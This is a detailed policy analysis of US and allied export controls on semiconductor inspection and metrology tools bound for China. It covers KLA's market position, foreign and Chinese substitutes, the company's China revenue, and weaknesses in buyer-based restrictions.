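BIS made a temporary exception to the control on toolmaking. Until 31 December 2026, suppliers can send items listed in the new inspection and metrology entries to workshops in China that make parts or equipment at the direction of a company based in the United States or certain allied countries. The exception does not cover companies with a Chinese majority owner.

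Because most American sales to China depend on who the buyer is, suppliers have had little reason to test the limits. Under a countrywide control, Factory A could buy the 25 nm inspector freely but would need a licence for the 20 nm one, so KLA would immediately have a strong reason to offer a tool just outside the limit.

### The electron microscope control of September 2024

Three months earlier, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had put one type of electron microscope under a much stricter control. *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) requires a licence to export the microscope, listed under entry 3B903, to any country. BIS presumes that it will deny applications for China and approve those for a group of close partners. Countries with equivalent controls can qualify for an exception to the licence requirement.

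The entry covers scanning electron microscopes for making very large, precise images of chips. Base, a website with an unofficial copy of the control list, gives several of its conditions. The microscope has to:

- calibrate positions within each image with a laser interferometer, which measures distance in wavelengths of light
- collect and store images of more than 200 million pixels
- overlap neighbouring images by less than 5% in each direction
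- have a stitching overlap of less than 50 nm where the images join.

With pixels 5 nm on a side, a square image of 200 million pixels covers about 71 micrometres in each direction. Imaging one layer of a 1 cm² chip would take about 20,000 such images. They have to line up closely to make it clear which wire in one image continues in the next.

Someone copying a chip needs such a mosaic, but a factory looking for defects doesn't, since it can compare neighbouring chips or photograph a sample of suspicious spots. METI's *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る省令等改正* (2024) makes this purpose clearer. It lists a microscope for imaging chips together with related software that generates multilayer data in GDSII, the standard file format for chip layouts. Together, they could turn pictures of a finished chip back into its design. BIS described its September controls as consistent with those of its partners, so 3B903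 was probably also meant to prevent reverse engineering.

The entry is therefore little evidence of how BIS views yield tools, but it does show that BIS would impose a countrywide control on an electron microscope when it could describe a narrow, sensitive use. The microscopes that review defects in ordinary factories have no such narrow use.

### Amendments in 2025 and 2026

The limits for patterned wafer inspection, wafer shape and overlay had not changed by May 2026. CISTEC (2026), a Japanese centre for information on export controls, reproduced the US text of 3B993.q.1 and q.2 with the same numbers as in December 2024.

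BIS seems to have widened the headings of both entries since December 2024, when they mentioned only equipment. The heading in Base's *ECCN 3B993* also covers "specially designed" components and accessories, and Base shows the same addition for 3B994. If these unofficial copies are accurate, a lens or laser made specially for a 20 nm inspector could now fall under the entry too.

On 28 May 2025, Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) added several US limits to its own export control list: the 21 nm defect size, the four source conditions, the 0.5 nm overlay accuracy and the 25 millisecond switching time. The amendment had no counterpart to the US entry for film and critical-dimension tools. Once an item is on Japan's list, exporters need METI's permission to export it, so whether an inspection tool detects 20 nm or 25 nm defects matters directly to a Japanese supplier.

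### How a tool can cross the line

The smallest defect a tool can detect depends partly on its settings. By Rayleigh's law, a tool can collect as much light from a 21 nm particle as from a 25 nm one if it spends 2.85 times as long on each spot. A tool that checks 20 wafers an hour at 25 nm would check about seven at 21 nm. This is a best case, because a slower scan also collects more unwanted light from the circuits. Still, a factory that needs to check only a few wafers might accept the lower speed.

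The entry does not state how to measure the limit, and BIS set no required detection rate, test wafer or scanning speed. A tool might find 95% of 25 nm particles but only 40% of 21 nm ones. It might also find a larger share of defects on a smooth film than on a dense memory pattern, or when engineers accept more false alarms. BIS was more careful with scanners, for which it defined both the finest feature and the overlay. But it left "overlay measurement accuracy" undefined for metrology tools, although a tool can give very repeatable results that are all wrong by the same amount.

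The phrase "designed or modified" makes the limit more workable because an exporter can look at what the maker intended and promised. An old tool does not fall under the entry just because an expert once found a 20 nm defect with it. But the phrase also gives the maker some influence over the classification through the specifications it writes, and it is unclear whether a customer who loads a slower, more sensitive recipe has "modified" the tool.

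Software causes a bigger problem for the film and critical-dimension entry. A factory could buy a tool without the model for non-planar transistors and add the model later. The hardware would be the same, but the tool would now fall under 3B994. The Bureau of Industry and Security partly addressed this in December 2024:

- Keys that give access to software or hardware now need the same permission as the product itself. BIS excluded keys that unlock dormant features, but warned that adding a feature may change an item's classification.
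- A supplier has to investigate before servicing a tool if a third party has altered it for a more advanced use that would normally require a licence.

The end-use control also covers the missing software if Factory B asks an American company for it. It is harder to stop a factory from writing its own model or buying one from a Chinese company. If the tool lets users export its raw measurements, the factory could analyse them on a separate computer. BIS also listed software for developing or producing tools in 3B994, but did not mention software for using them.

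BIS's December 2024 rule controls equipment that raises the hourly output of a listed DUV scanner by more than 1%, along with related software and technology. It has no equivalent entry for upgrades that make an inspection tool more sensitive. The wider headings may cover some physical parts, but they would not cover a model that a factory builds for itself.

A supplier could also design a tool to fall just outside the limits, often with little loss of performance. A 22 nm particle scatters only about a third more light than a 21 nm one, so an inspection tool sold with a 22 nm limit would be nearly as useful as one with a 21 nm limit. For the stand-alone overlay tool in the table, switching in 30 milliseconds instead of 25 adds about 12 seconds to a wafer with 2,500 measurements. The tool would then fall outside the entry even though it is more accurate than the entry requires.

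BIS had already faced this problem with memory chips. Its earlier definition of advanced DRAM relied on half-pitch, a measure of how closely the circuit lines are spaced. In December 2024 it replaced this with limits on cell area and memory density, because factories could pack in much more memory without reaching the old limit. In the same rule, it dropped a condition on vacuum or inert gas from some deposition entries, because the pressure varied between systems and BIS wanted the entries to depend on what a tool can do. Yet it wrote comparable design details into the overlay entry. An overlay entry based only on accuracy would be harder to avoid, but it would also cover more tools that 28 nm factories use.

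Conditions that depend on hardware are harder to get around. A factory can't turn a 200 mm tool into a 300 mm one by changing a setting, and adding an ultraviolet source usually means rebuilding the optics. These conditions separate old equipment from modern equipment well, but they don't distinguish a 28 nm factory from a 7 nm one, because both may use 300 mm wafers, immersion scanners and ultraviolet inspection tools.

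The entries also weaken the idea that BIS waited because it couldn't write a threshold. The old inspection entry already used defect size, and the 2022 definition of advanced-node logic already referred to non-planar transistors. In 2023, BIS could have combined these with a wafer size and a wavelength to produce a threshold about as imperfect as the one it published a year later. It could not have written, then or since, a limit that catches the tools advanced factories want without also catching some that older factories want, but that is more a reason for a light control than for no control.

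## Whether other suppliers could replace American tools

If a Chinese factory can buy an equally good tool from Japan, the Netherlands or Israel, KLA loses a sale under a US control and the factory is barely affected. This could explain why BIS kept some kinds of inspection and metrology tools off its lists for so long, but it doesn't fit others. In optical inspection of patterned wafers, the largest part of the market, KLA has no close foreign rival. BIS also listed etch tools more than a year earlier, even though a Japanese company could have supplied substitutes.

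### What KLA's overall market share hides

Estimates of KLA's share of the whole process control market differ. Castellano (2026), in *KLA Is Gaining Share as AI Chip Complexity Drives Up Yield Costs*, put it at 73.8% in 2025, with Applied Materials second at 9.8%. Smiley (2026), in *KLA Corportaiton (KLAC)*, a report for a University of Iowa investment fund, gave KLA about 60% and Applied Materials less than 8%. Part of the gap probably comes from how analysts define the market. Castellano's figures give KLA about $9.5 billion of a $12.9 billion market in 2025. The research firm Yole put the market at $19.1 billion, which would make KLA's share only half.

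Neither figure shows whether a factory could replace a particular tool. Research firms sell data on suppliers' market shares for each tool type, but little of it is public. Segment sizes are easier to find, because the Chinese toolmaker Skyverse published estimates by the research firm VLSI in its annual report summary, 中科飞测's *2025年年度报告摘要* (2026). The table lists estimated sales and KLA's main rivals for each segment. The rivals are listed based on the products they sell, not on measured market shares.

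| Tool type | World sales, 2024 | Main rivals to KLA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bright-field inspection of fine patterns | $2.79 billion | Applied Materials (US) |
| Mask inspection | $1.81 billion | Lasertec (Japan) |
| Inspection of coarser patterns | $1.46 billion | Onto (US), Camtek (Israel) |
| Unpatterned wafer inspection | $1.44 billion | Hitachi High-Tech (Japan) |
| Optical critical-dimension metrology | $1.30 billion | Onto (US), Nova (Israel) |
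| Dark-field inspection of fine patterns | $1.05 billion | Hitachi High-Tech (Japan) |
| Overlay metrology | $0.91 billion | ASML (Netherlands) |
| Electron-beam critical-dimension metrology | $0.87 billion | Hitachi High-Tech (Japan), Applied Materials (US) |
| Electron-beam inspection | $0.77 billion | ASML (Netherlands), Applied Materials (US) |
| Electron-beam review | $0.62 billion | Applied Materials (US), Hitachi High-Tech (Japan) |
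| Film metrology | $0.53 billion | Onto (US), Nova (Israel) |

A bright-field tool collects light reflected directly off the wafer, much like an ordinary microscope. A dark-field tool collects only scattered light, so defects appear as bright spots on a dark background. KLA's main bright-field tools use a broadband plasma lamp. KLA (2024) said it had installed about 3,000 of these systems over 40 years and filed about 1,000 related patents. KLA (2025) reported that its share of process control had grown by nearly 2.5 percentage points in five years, and cited strong demand for optical patterned wafer inspection. The main alternative supplier is also American, so a US control could cut a Chinese factory off from both.

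Buyers have more choice in electron-beam tools, but these account for only about 16% of the sales in VLSI's estimates. In December 2022, Applied Materials said it had become the largest supplier of electron-beam systems for process control, with more than half the market. Castellano (2026), in *Applied Materials Lost Share Across Key Semiconductor Equipment Markets in 2025*, called this claim selective because KLA still dominated inspection and metrology as a whole and optical inspection was gaining share. ASML and Hitachi High-Tech could replace many of Applied Materials' electron-beam tools but not KLA's optical tools, because electron beams are too slow to scan whole production wafers.

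Critical-dimension metrology also has several suppliers. SemiAnalysis' *How Onto Innovation Is Gaining Market Share From KLA* describes how Onto adapted an optical film-measuring technique to the stacked channels of the newest transistors, using software that builds a three-dimensional model. SemiAnalysis thought KLA's equivalent tools did this poorly because they lacked such software. But Onto is American too, so switching to it from KLA would not get a factory around US export controls. Nova, an Israeli company, may offer an alternative to KLA that is outside those controls.

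Even where a foreign tool exists, a factory can't always switch to it quickly. According to Smiley, changing supplier on a running production line means requalifying the process across hundreds of steps, at an "effectively prohibitive" cost. That claim is probably too strong, since Chinese factories have replaced foreign etch tools quickly. Still, foreign substitutes are probably more useful to a new factory than to an existing one.

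### What Japan and the Netherlands control

Japan has required export licences for 23 categories of advanced chipmaking equipment since July 2023. According to TrendForce's *U.S. Seeks to Extend Chip Equipment Controls to Maintenance* (2026), the list includes lithography, etch, deposition, cleaning and inspection equipment, and formally applies to every destination. Its inspection item covered tools designed for EUV masks and mask blanks, Lasertec's speciality. This item, like the similar US entry that followed in October, had little effect on Chinese production lines. Japanese companies could still sell wafer inspection and overlay measurement tools to China without a licence under this list until the trade ministry, METI, added most of the US limits in May 2025.

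The Dutch government acted after the United States and before Japan. In January 2025 it announced that, from 1 April, companies would need a national licence to export certain measuring and inspection equipment outside the European Union. The requirement matters most for ASML, the main Dutch maker of such tools. The Dutch and Japanese governments both acted within six months of the US rule, so they probably coordinated with Washington.

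Each government decides its own licence applications and can approve sales. TrendForce noted in July 2026 that the three countries still differed in their equipment lists, definitions of restricted buyers and maintenance rules. A Chinese company could therefore buy from a more lenient country or install a tool in an older factory that faces no direct restriction. A bill before Congress, the MATCH Act, would press allies to close these gaps.

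### A foreign tool for a marked company

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a foreign direct product rule for companies marked "Footnote 5" on the Entity List, partly to address "foreign availability concerns". This documents one reason the bureau extended US controls to foreign tools, but not why it had left American inspection tools off the control list before then.

The rule covers a foreign tool only if the tool fits a listed equipment entry, such as 3B992, 3B993 or 3B994, and has a link to US technology. A chip from a factory that uses certain American machines is one such link. BIS presumes that every chip comes from such a factory, so even one chip in a tool is a red flag that the seller has to resolve. Modern inspection tools contain many chips, so the link will seldom be hard to find. But most unpatterned wafer inspectors probably fit none of the entries,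 which would put them outside the rule however many chips they contain.

Whether the seller then needs a US licence depends on where the tool ships from and where the seller is headquartered. BIS exempted 33 countries from most of the requirement: Japan, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and 29 European countries, including the Netherlands. It did not exempt Israel, South Korea, Taiwan or Singapore. BIS explained that the exempted countries belong to multilateral export control regimes and have the legal power to control important equipment themselves. Membership can't have been the only test, because South Korea belongs to one of these regimes, the Wassenaar Arrangement.

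The table shows how the rule applies to two foreign-made tools bound for a marked company. The first, an inspection tool that finds 20 nm defects, falls under 3B993. The second, an optical film tool with software for non-planar transistors, falls under 3B994. Both contain chips that give them the necessary link to US technology.

| Seller and place of shipment | US licence for the inspector? | US licence for the film tool? |
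| --- | --- | --- |
| Japanese company, from Japan | No | No |
| Dutch company, from the Netherlands | No | No |
| Israeli company, from Israel | Yes | Yes |
| Japanese company, from Singapore | Yes | No |
| South Korean company, from South Korea | Yes, unless South Korea has an equivalent control | No |
| Chinese-owned company, from Japan | Yes | No |
| American company, from Singapore | Yes | Yes |

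Israel and South Korea get different treatment because the rule also uses Country Group A:5, an older list of close US partners that includes South Korea but not Israel. An Israeli company therefore needs a US licence for tools in all three inspection and metrology entries, including the old 3B992. The rule covers much of what Nova and Camtek could sell to a marked company, but leaves control of Hitachi High-Tech's and ASML's sales to their own governments.

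The exemption for Japan and the Netherlands did not depend on their having equivalent controls. Companies had to comply with the US rule from 31 December 2024, three months before the Dutch licence requirement took effect and about five months before Japan's amendment did. During those five months, a Japanese supplier could ship a 20 nm inspection tool to a marked company without a licence under either the US rule or Japan's equipment list.

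BIS also allows for foreign competition by reviewing an application case by case if an unrestricted foreign tool does the same job, unless the buyer's entry on the Entity List sets another policy. An Israeli supplier could therefore argue that refusing its licence would only send the order to Japan. The argument is weaker if Japan now controls the competing tool, though it could still succeed if a tool counts as unrestricted merely by being "not subject to" the US licence requirement.

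The rule does not cover Chinese factories outside the Footnote 5 group unless a company in that group is involved in the transaction. BIS created a second rule for foreign equipment going anywhere in China, but the only inspection tools it covers are those for EUV masks. So an Israeli company could sell the same 20 nm inspector to a 28 nm factory outside the group without needing a licence under either rule.

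### Why etch came before inspection

In *Caught in the Crossfire*, Patel and Ahmad (March 2023) explained how foreign competition could defeat a US control. They wrote that if the United States restricted dry etch tools, Chinese factories would rapidly replace tools from Lam Research, the American market leader, with tools from Tokyo Electron. Many forms of US control would not reach Tokyo Electron's tools because the company mainly designs and builds them in Japan. Patel and Ahmad thought a better target was a type of tool for which two American companies held about 95% of the market.

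Sales data support their view of etch. Tokyo Electron supplied 17.9% of the etch tools that YMTC, China's leading maker of flash memory, bought in 2021, according to Fuller. Lam Research supplied 46%. YMTC would still have had to qualify more Japanese tools for the steps that used Lam's, but it was already a Tokyo Electron customer.

Foreign availability alone can't explain the order in which BIS controlled these tools. A list ordered by how easily China could replace each American tool would have put bright-field inspection before etch. But BIS put four kinds of etch tool under countrywide control in October 2023 and did not list patterned wafer inspection tools until December 2024, under a lighter control.

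Some evidence also suggests that American dominance was a reason to control a tool in 2022. Fuller reports that the Commerce Department answered worries about unilateral controls by saying that American companies monopolised eleven pieces of equipment that advanced factories could not run without. The first equipment list, in October 2022, had eleven deposition items. Fuller does not connect the two numbers, and the match could be a coincidence. If the department did choose items because American companies monopolised them, KLA's bright-field tools would seem to have been an obvious choice too.

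Agreement with allies explains the timing of the etch controls better. Japan restricted etch equipment in July 2023, three months before BIS did, so the United States was no longer acting alone. BIS justified its new etch entries by saying that only members of the Wassenaar Arrangement could supply the tools. In 2023, neither Japan nor the Netherlands had a comparable control on wafer inspection. BIS may have waited because it could not get them to adopt one, but no public document says so. BIS eventually listed wafer inspection tools before its allies did, which suggests that it did not need an agreement already in force to act.

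Foreign availability is a more convincing reason for some of the remaining gaps. For example, the December 2024 critical-dimension entry leaves out electron microscopes, which Chinese factories could have bought from Hitachi High-Tech. But BIS also left out unpatterned wafer inspection and most DUV mask inspection, where KLA is strong, and included overlay, where ASML competes. It did not cite foreign supply as a reason for any of these choices.

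### China's own makers

Skyverse, based in Shenzhen, specialises in process control. Its revenue rose 49% in 2025 to 2.05 billion yuan, about $285 million. In the first quarter of 2026 it was 396 million yuan, up 35% from a year earlier, according to Stock Analysis' *Skyverse Technology Co., Ltd. (SHA:688361)* (2026), a financial data page. KLA's process control business had revenue of $10.95 billion in the year to June 2025, nearly 40 times Skyverse's 2025 revenue.

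Fuller found Chinese companies largely limited to simple tools in 2023, but Skyverse now offers far more. Its catalogue covers nearly every type of optical tool in the table of rivals above, apart from mask inspection. It launched its first electron-beam and X-ray products in 2025. Skyverse attributes part of its growth to a new dark-field inspector that uses a deep ultraviolet laser, a fourth-generation unpatterned wafer inspector and a third-generation overlay tool.

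Skyverse offers a wide range of tools, but they may not match KLA's. The company says it serves makers of advanced logic and memory chips, but its annual report summary doesn't give the chip generation each tool can handle or the smallest defect its inspection tools can find. For example, it says the bright-field tool is for patterned wafers at "multiple nodes". Without more specific figures, an outsider can't tell whether Skyverse could replace KLA at 7 nm or mostly at 28 nm and above.

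Skyverse also has far less money than KLA to spend on catching up. It spent roughly $90 million, or 32% of its revenue, on research and development in 2025, while KLA spent about $1.35 billion in its 2025 financial year. Skyverse reported a profit of 59 million yuan, but without one-off items such as subsidies and investment gains, it would have lost 123 million yuan.

Other Chinese companies make these tools. Wuhan Jingce had revenue of 1.81 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, up 31% from a year earlier, according to 精测电子's *2026年半年度报告摘要* (2026). That figure covers the whole group, which also sells equipment for testing display panels, so its sales to chip factories were smaller.

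Chinese suppliers were much stronger in etch and deposition well before 2025. The table adds up the shares that Fuller gives for Chinese toolmakers at three Chinese chipmakers.

| Buyer and period | Chinese share of etch purchases | Chinese share of deposition purchases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| YMTC, advanced memory, 2021 | 21% | 10% |
| Hua Hong, mostly older chips, January–October 2022 | 38% | 14% |
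| GTA, older chips, January–October 2022 | 87% | 53% |

For process control, Skyverse describes the domestic share only as fairly low and says KLA remains the largest supplier in China. Yole put the Chinese market at $4.45 billion in 2025, and Skyverse's revenue was equal to about 6% of that. Other domestic makers would raise the total, but their combined sales with Skyverse would have to be almost four times Skyverse's own to reach a quarter of the market. Chinese companies already supplied a quarter of the deposition tools bought by domestic foundries in the first ten months of 2022.

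Figures for all chipmaking equipment overstate China's self-sufficiency in inspection tools. Chinese-made tools were about 35% of those installed in the country's chip factories in 2025, up from 25% a year earlier, according to *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* (Wang, 2026). By value, the Chinese share of purchases was only about 23%, according to *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (이, 2026) in South Korea's Electronic Times. If both figures describe the same group of tools, the average Chinese tool cost a little over half as much as the average foreign one. Chinese factories are probably still importing many of the most expensive machines, including KLA's.

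### Do controls speed up Chinese substitution?

Opponents of broad controls fear that the controls will give companies like Skyverse the customers they need to catch up. Chinese factories have a stronger reason to try local tools when they can't count on foreign ones. The Electronic Times article credits US controls and a worldwide equipment shortage for China's faster move to domestic suppliers.

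Chinese chipmakers began shifting to domestic tools before the US equipment lists covered those tools, so the lists could not have caused the early shift. Chinese companies raised their share of domestic foundries' deposition purchases from 8.5% in 2020 to 25% in the first ten months of 2022, almost entirely before BIS created its deposition list that October. At GTA, foreign etch suppliers lost 45 percentage points of market share between 2021 and 2022, a year before BIS put etch tools under countrywide control. Earlier US action against Huawei and SMIC may have encouraged these purchases.

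Skyverse's revenue growth did not speed up after the new controls on wafer inspection tools took effect. Its revenue grew 55% in 2024, nearly all of which passed before the controls began, and 49% in 2025. One company's sales are not conclusive evidence, particularly because orders often become revenue only months later.

The 47% share of machinery tenders that the Semiconductor Industry Association cited is also weaker evidence than it looks. Fuller examined what appears to be the same analysis, by the investment bank Huatai, and found that it measured the number of machines instead of their value and covered only a few buyers. The more advanced factories were mostly missing from the analysis or had bought almost nothing from domestic suppliers.

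The research institute CSIS reviewed the wider evidence in *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. It points out that in 2015, before the United States began its recent series of chip controls, China set targets for replacing foreign chipmaking equipment, including a 30% domestic share at 20–14 nm by 2025. China also came to dominate solar-cell manufacturing equipment, which the United States never restricted. Research spending at the eight largest listed Chinese chip-equipment companies grew very quickly before and after the controls, though somewhat more slowly after 2021.

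CSIS finds that US action made Chinese leaders and companies more determined to replace foreign tools, but it distinguishes this determination from the ability to replace them. Since 2022, US rules have also made it harder for Chinese toolmakers to get American parts and expert help. For an inspection toolmaker, losing a good laser or detector could outweigh the benefit of a few new customers. CSIS cautions that its data fit more than one explanation, including that Chinese factories stockpiled foreign tools and so needed fewer domestic ones for a time.

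Making inspection tools is also harder to learn in isolation than many other kinds of toolmaking. KLA improves its tools with data from the world's most advanced factories, while Skyverse mainly has access to Chinese ones. Fuller warned that Chinese toolmakers could fall further behind if they lose touch with developments abroad. A control that forces SMIC to use Skyverse's tools in its advanced factory would give Skyverse better data and partly offset this disadvantage. The risk of helping Skyverse is therefore greatest at the factories that US controls are most intended to slow.

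Keeping inspection tools off the list may not have prevented much substitution. YMTC began a campaign to remove American technology from its supply chain in 2019, when no significant US export control applied to it, because it expected controls later. CSIS cites a report that more than 800 people at the company and its suppliers worked on the campaign full time. After October 2022, any Chinese factory buying from KLA had reason to prepare in the same way.

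## Whether restricting buyers can replace restricting tools

When BIS leaves a general-purpose inspection tool off its countrywide list, it relies on the end-use control and the Entity List to keep the tool out of advanced factories. These rules have cost KLA sales, so they do have an effect. But they work much better against factories BIS already knows are advanced than against ones about to become advanced, because a factory that moves from 28 nm chips to 7 nm still has the tools it bought for 28 nm.

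### KLA's sales to China

In October 2022 KLA stopped some supplies and services to customers in China and warned that it could lose up to $900 million of revenue in 2023. In April 2023 it said that official clarification had let it resume some shipments. After the December 2024 rules, it estimated a further loss of about $500 million for 2025.

The December 2024 estimate suggests that the earlier rules had left a gap. The end-use control had been in force for two years, yet KLA expected the new rules to cost it about 11% of its annual sales to China. Some of those sales may not have been to advanced factories, because the new rules also covered companies that BIS thought could support advanced production. But if the end-use control had already stopped all the sales that worried BIS, the new rules would have reduced KLA's sales very little.

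The next table shows KLA's revenue from China. KLA's fiscal year ends in June. The annual figures for 2023 to 2025 come from KLA's annual report, reproduced in edgar.tools' *SEGMENT REPORTING AND GEOGRAPHIC INFORMATION*. The others are sums of the quarterly figures in opencapital.sh's *Geographic · Revenue*, which match the annual report where the two overlap. The 2026 shares are calculated from the total revenue in KLA's quarterly filing.

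| Period | Revenue from China | Share of KLA's revenue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fiscal 2022 | $2.66 billion | 29% |
| Fiscal 2023 | $2.87 billion | 27% |
| Fiscal 2024 | $4.20 billion | 43% |
| Fiscal 2025 | $4.04 billion | 33% |
| First nine months of fiscal 2026 | $3.09 billion | 31% |
| January–March 2026 | $0.83 billion | 24% |

Sales dropped after both sets of rules and then recovered quickly. They fell 24% between the third quarter of 2022 and the first quarter of 2023, to $635 million, but passed $1 billion two quarters later. They fell 27% in the first quarter of 2025, to $793 million, and two quarters later reached $1.27 billion, the highest figure in the series.

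The timing fits the rules, but KLA's quarterly sales to China also swing widely at other times. Sales fell by 21% in the last quarter of 2021, a year before the controls began. They fell by 35% between the third quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, although BIS had not changed its limits for inspection tools.

KLA's warnings are also hard to check against its results. In calendar 2023, when it had expected to lose up to $900 million, its revenue from China rose by 15% to about $3.4 billion. The warning could still have been right, because KLA was estimating sales it would otherwise have made, and without the controls the figure might have been above $4 billion. In calendar 2025 its revenue from China fell by about $400 million, which is close to the estimate, but weaker demand could have caused part of the fall.

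### Why the growth is hard to interpret

China's share of KLA's sales rose from 27% to 43% in fiscal 2024, partly because KLA's other markets were shrinking. Its revenue from Taiwan fell from $2.49 billion to $1.74 billion, and its revenue from South Korea fell by about half. If sales outside China had held steady, China's share would have risen only to about 35%. The next year, Taiwan's spending nearly doubled, so China's share fell by ten points even though KLA's revenue from China fell by only 4%.

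The revenue itself did grow a lot, and there are at least three explanations:

- **More factories for older chips.** McGuire cites a report that almost 60% of the mature-chip factories that started production worldwide between 2023 and 2025 were in China. KLA could sell to most of them without a licence.
- **Stockpiling.** Chinese factories had reason to buy early in case BIS tightened the rules. They bought 90 of ASML's immersion scanners in 2024, according to McGuire, compared with 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022. New scanners need overlay tools to check their work, so some of KLA's sales probably followed.
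- **Purchases for advanced production.** A factory could have ordered tools for older chips and used them for newer ones.

KLA's revenue figures don't show whether the end-use control worked. The control may have cut off all of KLA's advanced customers in China while a building boom in older chips more than replaced the lost sales. The table would look much the same if some of the factories supposedly making older chips were secretly making advanced ones. KLA also reports revenue by shipping destination, so a sale to a foreign company's factory in China counts the same as a sale to SMIC, and the total includes servicing and KLA's smaller businesses.

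A countrywide control could cost KLA much of the roughly $4 billion a year it has been earning from China, since most of that presumably comes from tools that older factories can buy without a licence. The company is becoming less dependent on this business as its total revenue grows. I-Connect007 reported total revenue of $13.58 billion for fiscal 2026, and KLA (2026) reported $4.14 billion for the quarter to September 2026 alone.

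### A factory that upgrades after delivery

Suppose a factory makes 28 nm chips, and KLA ships it an inspection tool that finds 20 nm defects. The shipment doesn't need a licence. Two years later, the factory opens a 14 nm line and loads new settings into the tool.

US law treats a change of end use within a country as a transfer, and the end-use control applies to transfers as well as exports. But Factory A would have to ask for the licence itself, and if it didn't, BIS would have to discover the change. The supplier of some machines might notice because the factory orders new hardware, but changing the use of an inspection tool may require only new settings.

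Hua Hong has mostly made older chips, but it is the clearest current candidate for a move to advanced ones. McGuire testified in November 2025 that Huali, a chipmaker in the same group, was developing a 7 nm process. STEEL Team and colleagues later reported that SMIC was licensing its newest processes to Hua Hong. Any KLA tools that the group bought for older chips could now help it learn to make advanced ones.

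McGuire also lists new SMIC factories in Beijing, Shanghai and Tianjin. SMIC publicly describes them as 28 nm sites, but McGuire says evidence suggests they are working on technology well below 28 nm. The testimony doesn't cite that evidence, so this is a serious allegation from a well-placed former official, not a documented violation.

BIS still has some power over a tool after delivery, because American engineers can't service it for advanced production without a licence. Some machines may depend heavily on servicing. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at chip factories, and that some experts think the companies' tools would stop working within a year without that staff.

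Inspection tools seem to last longer without official servicing. KLA withdrew its American staff from SMIC's advanced operations in October 2022, but SMIC was still making advanced chips in 2025, apparently with better yields. It may have found parts and expertise elsewhere, or used its tools less efficiently. Ending official servicing did not quickly undo the effect of having sold SMIC the tools.

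### Neighbouring plants and unlisted affiliates

A company can also order a tool for an older plant and move it to an advanced one. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* reports that this is one of the main worries of lawmakers who want broader controls. Fuller says SMIC placed orders nominally for its older plants. These may be early examples, although an order doesn't show where the machine ended up.

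Distance would do little to stop a listed factory from using inspection tools sold to an unlisted one. McGuire names several Huawei-linked factories that were not on the Entity List and says that such factories often stand across the street from listed ones. Even if the tool stayed where it was, an advanced factory could send its wafers across the street and get back a map of their defects, because inspection leaves a wafer unchanged. This would be too slow, and too likely to contaminate the wafers, for routine checks between production steps, but it could help engineers develop a new process.

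The Entity List also has gaps in whom it names:

- **CXMT**, China's leading maker of DRAM, was not on the list when McGuire testified. The end-use control still applied to its advanced production, but suppliers had to work out for themselves which sales it covered.
- **GTX Semiconductor** was a company that McGuire says its owners created to get around the restrictions on ICRD, a listed research centre.
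- **SMIC's factory in Tianjin** was on the list, but BIS reviewed its licence applications more leniently than those of the parent company.

Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* points out that BIS has to assess each affiliate separately before adding it to the list. A company can set up a new subsidiary in less time. BIS tried to solve this in September 2025 by automatically extending the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms. It suspended that rule on 10 November, ten days before McGuire's testimony, as part of a trade truce with China.

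All these problems also affect etch and deposition tools, but they are worse for inspection tools because an order for an inspection tool reveals little about which chips the factory makes.

### The Select Committee's findings

The US House of Representatives has a Select Committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. In October 2025 it published *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report based on an investigation of the largest toolmakers' sales. McGuire summarises several of its findings:

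- Five Chinese factories now under comprehensive US controls were among the top thirty customers of every major American, Dutch and Japanese toolmaker from 2022 to 2024. They were SMIC Beijing, SwaySure, PST, SiEn and YMTC.
- The three leading American toolmakers, which include KLA, together sold more than $20 billion of equipment to China in 2024.
- ASML's and Tokyo Electron's revenue from Chinese buyers that American companies couldn't freely supply more than tripled between 2022 and 2024. Their total revenue from China grew by only half.
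- American toolmakers slowed their sales to restricted factories in the three months after the December 2024 rules.

The finding about the five factories doesn't show that anyone broke the law. BIS put at least SwaySure and SiEn on the Entity List only in December 2024, so toolmakers could have supplied them before that without an Entity List licence. A weakness of the list is that BIS identified these factories as a concern only after they had been major customers for up to three years and already had the tools.

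Toolmakers also had a legal way to supply factories already on the list. McGuire says foreign subsidiaries of American companies could sell these factories some equipment without a licence until December 2024, when BIS wrote new foreign direct product rules to cover those sales. KLA has factories in Singapore, Israel and Germany, according to edgar.tools, but McGuire doesn't say which companies used this route. The slowdown the committee found coincides with the 27% fall in KLA's sales to China in early 2025. Together they suggest that buyer-based rules can reduce sales quickly once BIS names the factory and restricts sales through foreign subsidiaries.

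When allies don't restrict the same buyers, their companies gain sales, as ASML and Tokyo Electron did, but KLA is less exposed to this because its optical inspection tools are hard to replace. McGuire overstates this advantage by saying that five American, Dutch and Japanese companies hold the entire market for inspection and metrology tools. Hitachi High-Tech, Lasertec, Nova and Skyverse also sell such tools and are not among the five.

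### McGuire's proposals

McGuire concluded that BIS can't keep up with China's building programme and complex company structures by naming buyers. A countrywide control makes diversion inside China much harder, because the tool never gets there. The testimony backed two recommendations from the Select Committee that would affect inspection and metrology tools:

- Require a licence for every tool that can process 300 mm wafers, and refuse the applications.
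- Do the same for everything in 3B993 and 3B994, which at present affect only certain buyers.

A supplier couldn't evade the 300 mm rule by advertising a slightly weaker tool, as it can with the 21 nm limit. The rule would also cover unpatterned wafer inspection, which the current entries miss. But factories use 300 mm tools to make chips as old as 90 nm, so the rule would end most American tool sales to China. McGuire considers this an advantage, because China is on course to make 47% of the world's mature chips by 2027, up from 34% in 2023. BIS said its rules were meant to slow advanced production, and the 300 mm rule would be much harder to justify to people who don't also want to limit China's production of mature chips.

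McGuire would keep the buyer-based rules as well and make them stricter. The testimony called on BIS to:

- list every factory connected with SMIC, YMTC, CXMT or Huawei
- suspend the exemptions for 33 allied countries until they match US controls
- require licences for foreign engineers who service tools in advanced Chinese factories
- bar any factory that uses American tools from also using Chinese ones.

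To restrict servicing, BIS would use an existing prohibition on dealing in illegally exported goods and presume that any listed advanced factory has such goods. These measures would reach the tools China already has, which new list entries cannot do.

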